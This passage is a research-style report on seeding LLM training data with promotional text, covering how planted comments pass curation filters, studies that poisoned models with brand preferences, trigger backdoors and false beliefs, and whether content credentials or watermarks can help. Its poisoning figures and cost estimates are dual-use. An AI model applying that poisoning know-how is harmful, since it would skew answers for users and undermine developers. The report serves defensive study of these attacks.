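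The authorities had still brought few cases. Fu Zhong, the former prosecutor quoted earlier, told the newspaper that such cases require knowledge of law, media and platforms, and that local officials are still learning how the trade works. Many practitioners don't believe they are breaking the law. Lian said evidence is hard to gather because an assistant that gives a skewed answer today may give a normal one tomorrow. Each party can also deny responsibility. The brand can blame its agency, the agency can call its work content optimisation, and the AI company can say it only crawled the page.

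An investigator cannot fine anyone without showing who was responsible, so this part of the sceptics' proposal needs the records they dismiss. Signed crawl records would help show what each account published, but evidence of payment is more likely to be in the books of the agency or the news site. A regulator may be able to demand those books, but a model developer cannot.

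## How much seeded text reaches a corpus and changes a model

A developer has little reason to pay for records, tiers, filters and prosecutions if planted text seldom gets into a corpus, or has no effect on the model when it gets in. Supporters and sceptics of these defences disagree on both points, partly because most of the evidence is recent and comes from models much smaller than those in common use.

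### From a comment box to a corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text gets in. Their method, HalfLife, follows a comment that an outsider posts under someone else's page, such as the boot review. The page has to accept comments, the crawler and the extraction program have to keep the comment's text, and the curation pipeline has to keep the page. The chance that a randomly chosen web page carries a planted comment into the corpus is therefore

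P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text kept, if it does) × P(page passes the filters, if the text is kept).

To estimate these chances, the researchers examined 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. They did not post anything on live sites. They took the stored pages, replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction program that Ai2 uses. It kept the planted text 71.9% of the time. Ai2's simple rules then passed 28.8% of the pages, its English filter passed 40.4% of those, and its quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder. Together, the filters kept 5.5%, so

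0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

That is about one crawled page in 750. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the pool from which Ai2 drew its corpus, so comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies. The comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's reach, because it assumes that somebody has posted on every page with a comment system and counts the whole page when the planted comment is only a few dozen words of it.

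A seller would probably reach a smaller share of pages. One who used only the 23% of comment pages that accept posts without an account would reach about 0.03% of crawled pages. The stored HTML also doesn't show which sites run spam filters on their servers, or how quickly moderators delete posts. Graf and colleagues confirmed that automated comments go through on their own test copies of WordPress with default settings, but many site owners change those settings.

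The wording of a comment had little effect on whether its page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve the pass rate either. Because the filters score whole pages, a good page can pass with almost any comment, including one that claimed gravity does not exist in Australia. A seller would therefore gain more from choosing well-written pages than from improving the comments.

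HalfLife's figures for comments don't cover whole articles, such as those promoting the bicycle maker, which would have different odds of reaching a corpus. A seller who owns the page doesn't need a comment box, and an extraction program should usually keep an article's main text. But the crawler has to find the page, and the article has to pass any language filter. Ai2's English filter would discard nearly all of the Chinese network's articles, while a developer of Chinese models would want to keep Chinese text.

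### Why display advertisements fail and reworded claims survive

A company can buy automated display advertising on thousands of sites at once, but Common Crawl stores pages before these advertisements load. When Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in the archive, they found no text advertisements, and about 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

Some crawlers do run JavaScript, so the team reloaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame loaded from another site, and browsers hide the contents of such frames from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it from advertisers. This text consisted of stray program code and links that Google shows when no advertisement fills the slot. Frames protect training data by accident, since advertising networks use them to separate advertisements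 from the surrounding page.

Machine rewriting is a less reliable barrier because it defends well against some kinds of sabotage but poorly against advertising. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test this, Graf and colleagues split documents containing planted text into paragraphs and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. A paraphrase is supposed to change the wording and keep the meaning, so it removes most trigger phrases and gibberish but should keep a claim like "Citroën handles rough roads better than Renault".

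Rewriting may even help the claims that survive it. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied models that had learned from conflicting texts. The models learned faster from formal writing with few spelling errors and tended to favour it when texts conflicted, and larger models had a stronger preference. A rewritten advertisement would have the tone of an encyclopedia. Even without rewriting, an agency's clean copy might have an advantage over a real customer's hasty, misspelt complaint.

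### Teaching a model to prefer Citroën

Graf and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test how planted text in a corpus affects a model. They wrote 60 short questions and answers for each of three pairs of rivals, always favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They used 40 texts from each set for training and kept 20 for testing. They planted the promotional texts in Ai2's web text at three poison rates and trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the result, using about 40 tokens per parameter.

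Each test paired a question with two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. A model's score is how often it assigned the higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size, before and after supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations.

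| Parameters | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

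At a poison rate of 0.001%, or one token in every 100,000, the largest model's score rose 11.2 points, from 52.5% to 63.7%. After fine-tuning, the shift was 2.3 points. The test had 20 questions for each of three pairs, so 2.3 points is between one and two questions out of 60 and could easily be chance. With a hundred times as much planted text, the shift after fine-tuning was still only 2.6 points.

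The format of the text also affected how much of the change remained after fine-tuning. The results in the table come from texts laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could spot easily. The researchers also tried texts without speaker labels, which are closer to a real comment. At the highest poison rate, these texts moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by 18.2 points before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning the score was 0.3 points below the clean model's.

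The experiment has several limits besides the size of the models. The researchers put the texts straight into the training data, so they did not trace a planted comment from a web page to a trained model. The 40 texts were about 50 tokens each, so each would have appeared about 260 times to make up 0.001% of the largest model's corpus. A real pipeline might remove some of that repetition. The inclusion estimate is based only on Ai2's pipeline. The score measures which of two prepared answers is more probable, so a model can favour Citroën on that test and still recommend a Toyota when someone asks what to buy.

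### Does fine-tuning remove the preference?

An earlier experiment was less reassuring. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were planted. One test used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and taught the models to prefer, for example, HP printers to Epson ones. The planted preferences were still measurable after supervised fine-tuning and further training on preferences between answers. Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of companies from this study.

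The number of models the researchers trained implies that one model of each size learned all 100 comparisons. The 0.1% was therefore split among them, leaving each comparison with an average of about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. The researchers' better-known finding that a total poison rate of 0.001% can be enough applies only to a different attack, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce gibberish.

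The studies used different fine-tuning data, and neither tested whether that explains their different results. Commercial developers do far more training after pretraining than either team did. The extra training could remove more of a planted preference, or leave it unchanged if none of the examples concerns printers.

Newer work also complicates the trend with model size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to take an unwanted action when a trigger appeared. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning all used clean data. At a poison rate of 0.1%, one type of trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. Planted documents written in ordinary prose also had longer-lasting effects than those that imitated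 conversations. Graf and colleagues found the opposite on both points in their larger models.

A likely reason is that clean fine-tuning examples seldom contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the behaviour it sets off. But these examples often include balanced answers to people choosing between products, which may train the model to give balanced answers about cars too. If so, ordinary fine-tuning would defend better against commercial seeding than against sabotage. No experiment has yet compared its effect on the two in the same models.

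### What 250 documents can do

The smallest successful campaign in this research used 250 documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

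The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the additional clean text in the larger corpora did not dilute the attack. The team found a similar pattern when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger.

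Almost any company could afford to plant 250 articles, but there are good reasons to doubt that a number found for a trigger phrase carries over to brand preferences. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so a larger corpus adds no text that contradicts the planted documents. With brands such as Citroën and Renault, a larger corpus adds more honest text about them, and each additional road test may counteract the advertising a little.

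Souly and colleagues got models to produce gibberish with about 250 documents, but gibberish is unusually simple to learn. Hu and colleagues planted ten times as many documents, about 2,500, among 100 billion tokens. Their largest model took the unwanted action on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Souly and colleagues caution that they tested a narrow range of behaviours and did not check whether the effects survive realistic fine-tuning.

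Documents also vary widely in length. Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 documents to calculate that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. But the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a planted comment has about 50. If the total number of tokens matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match 250 of those documents.

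### Count or rate?

How much text a seller must plant depends on whether a planted preference requires a certain number of tokens or a certain share of the corpus. For Graf and colleagues' largest model, which trained on 52 billion tokens, a poison rate of 0.001% was 520,000 tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same rate is 150 million. At 50 tokens a comment, matching the number of tokens takes about 10,000 surviving comments, while matching the rate takes 3 million. If about 4% of posted comments survive extraction and filtering, as HalfLife's figures imply, a seller would have to post about 76 million comments to match the rate.

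Souly and colleagues' results suggest that, for triggered gibberish, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus. The brand experiment provides some evidence on whether the same holds for ordinary preferences, because its larger models were trained on larger corpora. Multiplying each corpus's size by its poison rate gives the approximate number of planted tokens, and several models saw similar numbers at very different rates.

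| Planted tokens | Parameters | Poison rate | Shift before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |

The number of planted tokens predicts the shift better than their rate does, at least before fine-tuning. At about 270,000 planted tokens, and again at about 2.7 million, a tenfold difference in rate changes the shift by less than two points. The gap is larger at around half a million tokens, where the model with the lower rate shifted about five points less. Models with the same rate differ much more, with shifts ranging from 3.0 to 11.2 points at 0.001%.

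This result makes the threat look more serious, but it has to stretch a long way to reach a commercial model. The largest corpus in the experiment was 20 times the size of the smallest, while one of 15 trillion tokens would be nearly 300 times larger again. Model size varied along with corpus size, too, and larger models may simply learn more from each document, which would hide some dilution. (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, relate the poison rate to a model's loss of general quality, but they did not measure preferences.)

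Suppose that the 1,185 articles in the bicycle maker's campaign averaged 1,000 tokens and all entered a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They would total about 1.2 million tokens, more than twice the number that moved the largest model by 11.2 points. They would also make up only about 0.000008% of the corpus, less than a hundredth of the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested. Campaigns of this size could already be shifting the preferences of pretrained models if the effect depends on the number of seeded tokens, but developers could reasonably ignore them if it depends on their share of the corpus.

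### Evidence from larger models

No published experiment has planted brand preferences in the pretraining of a model near the size of the leading commercial ones. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, an already trained model with 70 billion parameters. Without using a trigger, they fine-tuned it on machine-written documents that treated a false claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

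The model usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Plausible claims needed fewer documents and held up better when the researchers challenged the model about them. A claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was much more fragile. The advantage of plausible claims is worrying for brand preferences, because a claim that one decent dehumidifier is better than another is plausible.

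When the researchers rewrote the documents to cite respected institutions, invented ones or none, the model adopted the claims about equally well in each case. An agency may therefore not need to impersonate a leading hospital to influence training, even if doing so helps persuade human readers.

Fine-tuning at the end of training is a much easier setting for the attacker than pretraining. The planted documents made up half the text, and no later training weakened their effect. The figure of 2,000 to 10,000 is therefore probably optimistic for a seller.

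Seeded text costs far less to generate than to publish. For the experiment, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens, for $16 to $80, depending on the model they used. At those prices, generating 150 million tokens would cost $120 to $600. Publishing them as 150,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $162,000 at $1.08 a post, the price of the GEO package described earlier. A large company could afford that if it was willing to wait for an uncertain result.

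Medical misinformation can also change a model's answers without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (Alber et al., 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular dataset, in which 0.001% of the training tokens were replaced with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, harmful answers rose by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have had no warning. Brand preferences would probably be just as hard to notice, since few benchmarks include questions about which liver tablets are best.

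### When rivals seed too

Each of these experiments has one attacker, whereas commercial seeding has many. If Renault's agency publishes as much as Citroën's, the two campaigns may largely cancel each other out. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) came close to testing this in *Layer of Truth*. They continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts that made competing claims about 52 simple subjects. Some texts gave the capital of France as Paris, for instance, and others as Marseille.

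When 10% of the texts about a subject were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. When 50% were false, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and when 90% or more were false, over 55% of the time. These shares of false text are for each subject, not for a whole corpus. The results suggest that a claim's strength depends a good deal on how much competing text there is, which supports measuring seeded text as a share of the text on its subject.

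At an even split, the models still favoured the truth, presumably because they had learned about Paris in earlier training. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports more generally that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. Neither advantage helps much when two little-known brands both call themselves the best, because there may be no correct answer and the model may have no earlier knowledge of either brand.

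Even if competition between sellers keeps a model from favouring any one of them, the model could still favour companies that pay for seeding over those that don't. Suppose three bicycle makers each publish 1,000 articles and a fourth has 50 honest reviews. Each of the first three supplies about a third of the text, so none dominates. The fourth supplies less than 2%, and a model trained on this mixture might rarely mention it.

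### Planted text in later models

A seller may have more than one chance to get an article into a corpus, because developers build new corpora from old crawls as well as recent ones. If a crawler stored a promotional article in 2024 and the seller deleted it in 2025, the archived copy could still enter a corpus in 2030. An article that one developer's filters reject may also pass another's. Several years of modest campaigns could add up if the effect on a model depends on the number of seeded documents, but if it depends on their share of the corpus, the corpus's growth would offset some of the accumulation.

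Developers also update models by continuing their training on new text. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the trigger that made a model switch to German, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. New seeded articles each year could restore a weakened effect. In Churina and colleagues' tests, answers often stayed stable for a long time and then changed abruptly, so a developer who sees no effect after two updates cannot assume that a third will be harmless.

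A new model may also inherit planted claims from an older model's answers, though some would be lost. If each round of rewriting kept 65.3% of the claims, about 28% would remain after three rounds. The true figure could be higher, because a claim that has survived one rewriting is probably clear enough to survive another.

### An experiment that would settle the question

An experiment that planted preferences for many invented brands in the same models would settle most of this. Researchers could invent 300 brands, set them in a fictional country so that no customer looks for them, and randomly assign 75 to each of four groups with 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 promotional documents per brand. At 500 tokens each, the 832,500 documents would contain about 416 million tokens and cost less than $1,700 to write at Slocum and colleagues' higher price.

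The researchers would add the documents to a private copy of a crawl, without publishing them, and run the whole copy through a real curation pipeline. They would then train models of the same size on corpora of 150 billion, 1.5 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, and give each model the full training that turns it into an assistant. With web search turned off, they would ask each assistant for recommendations and count how often it named each brand. The counts for brands with no added documents would show how often a name comes up by chance.

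Real products have honest reviews, so half the brands in each group would also need them, in numbers that grow with the corpus. Some pairs of brands would compete directly, to test whether rival campaigns cancel each other out. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether fine-tuning removes more or less of the preference as models grow. Graf and colleagues found that it removes more, while Hu and colleagues found that it removes less.

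Most research groups can't afford to train on 15 trillion tokens, but large developers do it anyway. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless patterns in their large training runs, at several poison rates, to find out which last. Invented brands would work well for this, and the added cost would be tiny.

If 1,000 documents had the same effect in all three corpora, campaigns as small as the bicycle maker's would be a realistic threat to commercial models, and expensive defences would be much easier to justify. Few sellers could afford to influence training if the number of documents needed grew in proportion to the corpus, and developers would then do better to spend the money on protecting retrieval.

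## Whether content credentials can work for web text

A developer could spend less on checking sources if publishers did part of the work. The signed records described earlier begin only when a crawler fetches a page. A content credential is signed metadata that stays attached to a piece of content and states its origin and edits. If the hiking blog attached one to its boot review, the record would begin with the publisher. The NSA and its partners recommend content credentials for tracking the origin of training data and list them among the defences against inaccurate information.

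The main format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The coalition published the first version in December 2021. Four years later it added a way to embed a credential in plain text.

### How a credential works

C2PA (2026) defines the format in a long technical specification. Suppose the blog's publishing software supports it. When the blogger publishes the review, the software:

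1. writes assertions, which are statements about the article, such as when the software created it and what edits it made;
2. computes a hash of the article and adds that as another assertion, which ties the credential to exactly this content;
3. lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key;
4. asks an outside service for a time-stamp, if it can, to show when the signature existed;
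5. packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, the technical name for a content credential, and attaches it to the article.

A checking program recomputes the hashes and verifies the signature. It then looks at the signer's certificate, in which an authority confirms who holds the key. C2PA keeps a list of authorities it accepts. If the certificate comes from an authority the checker doesn't accept, the manifest can still be "valid" but not "trusted". Anyone who runs a checker can add other authorities or individual signers they already know, so a developer could add its licensed publishers.

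Since January 2024, C2PA has intended its list for hardware and software, so the signer is normally a camera or a program, not a person. The format also separates statements the signer makes from those it only passes on, such as information typed in by a person. The blog's software might therefore sign the publication date as its own statement but only pass on the byline. A separate specification, *Identity Assertion* (2024), lets a named person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and add it to the manifest. This optional part matters most for commercial seeding, because without it a developer may learn only which program the seller used.

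### Attaching a credential to text

In 2025, C2PA still advised publishers to keep manifests for text files in a separate store. Version 2.4 of its specification has three methods for text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Encypher sells credential services and says it wrote C2PA's text specification.

| Method | Where the manifest goes | Typical use |
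|---|---|---|
| HTML | In the page's head, or at an address to which the head links | Web pages |
| Structured text | In a comment or header block, in full or as an address | Program code, Markdown |
| Unstructured text | In invisible characters after the last word | Passages that people copy and paste |

For a web page, the hash covers the HTML exactly as the site stores it, except for the manifest if the page contains one. According to writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, a program that implements this method, any later rewriting breaks the credential, even if a publishing system only changes the style of quotation marks or removes extra spaces.

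This rule works badly for the boot review because the readers' comments are in the same HTML. Each new comment would break the credential until the blog signed the page again. If the software re-signed the page automatically, the blog's signature would soon cover a planted comment about liver tablets.

The plain-text method encodes the manifest as variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between forms of the character before them. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 of them, one for each possible byte. Each takes three or four bytes to store, so a 5,000-byte manifest would grow to about 19,700 bytes, perhaps three times the size of the review. The documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a program that implements the method, describes the method as suitable only where no other is feasible.

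Constable and Hadley (2026) object, in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for Unicode's technical committee, that the method breaks the standard's rules for these characters, although they think it unlikely to disrupt searching or display. They suggest that the EU's AI Act may have created some urgency, because Article 50 requires AI providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form. Such a mark would be of limited use against seeding, because it would show that a model wrote an article but not who paid for it, and models also write many honest articles.

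### The signed review in the pipeline

Common Crawl stores the HTML that a server sends, so a manifest inside the page should reach the archive intact. The preferred form in the specification, however, is a link to the manifest. If the page has only that link, the archive will contain the address, but the manifest may have disappeared by the time a developer looks for it.

Text extraction is much more destructive. The extraction program discards the page's head, which contains the manifest or a link to it. Even if the developer has saved the manifest, its hash won't match the extracted text because it covers the original HTML.

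A credential stored as invisible characters in an article's text might survive extraction, but the signature check would still fail if the extraction program had changed the spacing or dropped a caption. Cleaning programs can also delete invisible characters, as the one in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) does. If 5,000 of these characters survived, a filter that rejects documents with too many symbols might discard the article because of its signature.

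Quoting an article also breaks the link between the text and its credentials. The invisible characters are at the end of the article, so a reader who copies only two paragraphs leaves them behind. If the reader copies the ending as well, the manifest won't match the excerpt. Duplicate removal may then keep an unsigned copy from another site, since Ai2's pipeline favours the most recent copy.

C2PA offers a partial remedy called a soft binding, such as a fingerprint that stays similar when the content changes slightly. A developer could use it to match a copy to the signed original's manifest. But *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that attackers can craft content to match somebody else's fingerprint. An agency might change "these boots leak" to "these boots never leak" and still have the review matched to the honest reviewer's credential.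 C2PA doesn't allow a soft binding to replace an exact hash, so the developer should treat a match only as a lead.

Nobody appears to have published a test that follows a C2PA credential from a web page through a crawl and a curation pipeline. The nearest evidence comes from *Innamark* (2025), which compared several ways of hiding messages in Unicode characters. All the messages survived changes to font, colour, size and boldness, but none survived retyping. Extraction programs alter text in different ways, so these results are only a rough guide.

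The crawler therefore has to check the credential at collection, while it still has the original HTML. It should fetch any linked manifest immediately, then store the signer, the time-stamp and the result of the check in its own signed entry for the page. The pipeline can then attach that entry to the extracted text, using the table that connects original pages to their text. Checking early also matters because a manifest without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires.

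Checking credentials should take little computing. If each check took a thousandth of a second, checking all 2.20 billion pages in the November 2026 crawl would take about 25 days on one processor core, or about an hour on 600. Fetching linked manifests would take more work, since each signed page would need a second request.

### Signing the page or the archive

Publishers and crawlers have other ways to sign web content. With signed HTTP exchanges, a format promoted by Google, a site signs the whole response, including the page's address, so that another server can deliver the page on its behalf. Someone else can check this signature later, whereas HTTPS, the encryption that most websites use, only protects the page on its way to the crawler. The signature lasts at most seven days, so here too the crawler would have to check it promptly and record the result.

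An archive's maker can sign the collection instead. WACZ, a format for packaging archived pages, lets the maker sign a list of hashes that covers the package. C2PA can also cover a collection of files with one manifest, and its specification gives the folders of an AI training set as an example.

Signing an archive is far easier to introduce than having millions of publishers sign their pages, because one crawler operator can do it alone. It would also cover pages without a publisher's signature, and the archive signature could still be checked after text extraction as long as the operator kept the originals. But the signature shows only what the crawler received, which may have come from an impostor.

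A credential from the publisher adds evidence about who issued the page. The publisher signs the article, and the crawler signs the page, the credential and the result of the check, so the two signatures work well together.

### Who attaches credentials now

Adoption is furthest along in photography. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA support in October 2023. *Dream machine* (2026) also lists models from Sony, Nikon and Canon, and says Nikon's support is part of the workflow at the Associated Press and Reuters. Adobe's editing programs and some image generators can attach credentials. Browsers and platforms are adding ways to check them, but most upload processes still remove them.

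These lists show which products support credentials, but not how often people use them. There seem to be no public figures on how much web content has credentials. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2018 study by the company Imatag, which found copyright metadata on only 3% of online images. That figure is old and concerns ordinary, unsigned metadata, but it suggests that such labels rarely survive on the web.

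For text, the visible activity consists mainly of specifications and programs for developers. There is no public count of signed articles, and no sign that major news sites routinely sign their text. Any share of Ai2's corpus that had valid text credentials would almost certainly be tiny, because its web pages date from 2024 or earlier, before C2PA's plain-text method existed. (Encypher's program does carry a signed attestation of how it was built, so the software for signing text has better provenance than most of the text.)

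### What a missing credential means

So little text is signed that a developer can infer almost nothing from a missing credential. The publisher may never have heard of C2PA, or a content system may have removed the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) concludes that a missing credential leaves an item's origin unknown, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats credentials as evidence only when they are present.

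Suppose sellers planted 10 of every 10,000 web pages. The table shows how many planted pages a developer would find in 10,000 signed and 10,000 unsigned pages, depending on who signs.

| Honest pages signed | Planted pages signed | Planted per 10,000 signed | Planted per 10,000 unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0 | 10.1 |
| 1% | 20% | 196 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 0% | 0 | 99 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 10 |

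If 1% of honest publishers sign their pages and sellers don't, an unsigned page is hardly more likely to come from a seller than an average page is. Even if 90% of honest publishers signed, about 99% of unsigned pages would still come from honest publishers.

The second row is more worrying because developers who gave signed text extra weight early on could end up favouring sellers. Agencies would then have a commercial reason to sign, while a hobby blogger might never bother. If 20% of planted pages and 1% of honest pages were signed, a signed page would be about 20 times as likely as an average page to be planted.

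A missing credential is more informative if the developer knows whether the publisher usually signs its articles. Suppose a newspaper has signed every article since January and publicly promised to continue. If an unsigned article appears under its name in March, the developer should check it, especially if it is on another site. The newspaper's software may have failed, so the developer should hold the article back but not treat it as fake.

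### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential, like any signature, shows who signed the content and that it hasn't changed since, but not that its statements are true. The NSA and its partners acknowledge this in their guidance, quoting a description of credentials as context that helps people judge authenticity. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that readers still have to decide whether to trust the signer. C2PA's own principles rule out judging whether provenance is good or bad.

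*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the format because it guarantees less than its advocates sometimes suggest. For example, it does not protect any bytes that the signer has placed in an excluded range. This is a smaller problem for web pages than for photographs, because a page that links to its manifest has no excluded range. A more practical weakness for text is that an attacker can replace the manifest. An agency could copy an honest review, sign it under its own name and obtain a valid credential.

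The bicycle maker can also sign its own advertisements, but a signature can make the company answerable for them. If a credential identifies the bicycle maker, the company cannot easily deny having issued an article or quietly change it later. Credentials also make it harder to impersonate a hospital, but only if the hospital signs its real pages and the developer expects a signature.

The reply is strongest for removal. An agency can post under different account names on 40 sites, and a developer may not realise that the accounts belong together. If the agency signs all its articles with one key, the developer can find and remove them with a single rule. However, the developer would have to keep its own list of unwanted signers, because C2PA lets the agency's earlier time-stamped signatures remain valid after an authority revokes its certificate.

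How much this helps depends on who holds the signing key. If a video site signs everything its users post, blocking that signer would remove honest users' posts along with the agency's. If each account has its own certificate, the agency can get many. At the Chinese network's average of 235 articles per account, a $100 certificate, for example, would add about 43 cents to each article, which is affordable beside a price of $1.08 per post. The identity check is the useful obstacle, if the authority stops one agency from collecting certificates under different names.

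### Authors who need to stay anonymous

Identity checks create a problem for honest people who have reasons to hide their names, such as an employee who reports a safety fault or a patient who describes a drug's side effects. If developers strongly preferred text from named signers, models would learn less from these people and more from the companies they criticise.

C2PA makes credentials optional and encourages software makers to let creators control what provenance they include. A later editor can redact many kinds of assertion, though the manifest must record that something was removed. When a program queries an authority to check that a certificate is still valid, an observer may learn which item the program is checking, so C2PA makes that query optional. A crawler that checks every page in bulk would reveal much less about any particular reader.

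As a reasonable compromise, a patient could sign every post with the same pseudonymous key and build a history without giving a name. A forum could instead sign a statement that the author has had an account for five years, without revealing who the author is. Both approaches would help a developer distinguish an established contributor from an account created last week, although an agency can create accounts and wait until they look established.

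Pseudonyms can also expose the people they are meant to protect. If someone links one signed post to the patient who wrote it, the shared key links all the others. Using a new key for each post avoids this but gives up the history that made the signature useful. Developers should therefore keep accepting unsigned text from places where anonymity has a purpose, and judge it by other means.

### Counting and testing signed pages

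Researchers could resolve much of the uncertainty by searching a random sample of Common Crawl's stored HTML for the two markers that C2PA uses in web pages. If a million sampled pages contained neither marker, the share of all crawled pages with one would very probably be below three in a million, or fewer than about 6,600 pages in the November 2026 crawl. If the search found some, the researchers could check how many credentials still verified and whether they identified a publisher or only a piece of software.

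A second test would follow credentials through processing. Researchers could sign several thousand pages by each method, make copies of them and quotations from them, and run everything through Ai2's published pipeline. They would record where each credential failed and whether a result saved by the crawler stayed attached to the right text.

The value of content credentials for filtering web text depends on whether signed pages contain less planted text than similar unsigned ones. To test this, reviewers would need to compare product pages from sites of similar age and size without knowing which pages were signed. If 2% of the unsigned pages and 1% of the signed ones were planted, the study would need about 2,300 pages of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would have to repeat the study after a large developer began to favour signed text, because agencies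 would have little reason to sign planted text before then.

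## Whether watermark detection can find seeded text

Content credentials depend on publishers choosing to sign, and text extraction usually breaks them. A watermark, the statistical pattern that some models leave in their text, needs no help from the publisher. The pattern is in the choice of words, so copying an article, crawling it or stripping its formatting doesn't remove the pattern. Sellers already mass-produce text with AI models. The publishing system that promoted the imaginary wristband, for instance, generated the articles itself. A developer who could detect watermarks might hope to find such articles in a crawl and drop them.

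### Counting green tokens

The best-known method dates from 2023. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, noted that developers would need to detect machine-written text and keep it out of training data, and they proposed a way to mark it. Suppose a model is writing about hiking boots and its last token was "sturdy". The watermarking program then:

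1. computes a hash of that token and uses it to start a random number generator;
2. uses the generator to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list;
3. adds a small bonus to the score of every green token before the model chooses the next one.

If "light", "comfortable" and "waterproof" would all fit, the bonus makes a green one more likely. If only one word fits, the bonus has hardly any effect. The lists change with the preceding token, so no word is always green and readers notice nothing. Anyone who knows how the program makes the lists can recreate them later and count the green tokens, without running the model. The count gives a score,

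z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is how many of them are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should produce about γT green tokens. The square root is the standard deviation of that number, so z measures how many standard deviations the count lies above chance.

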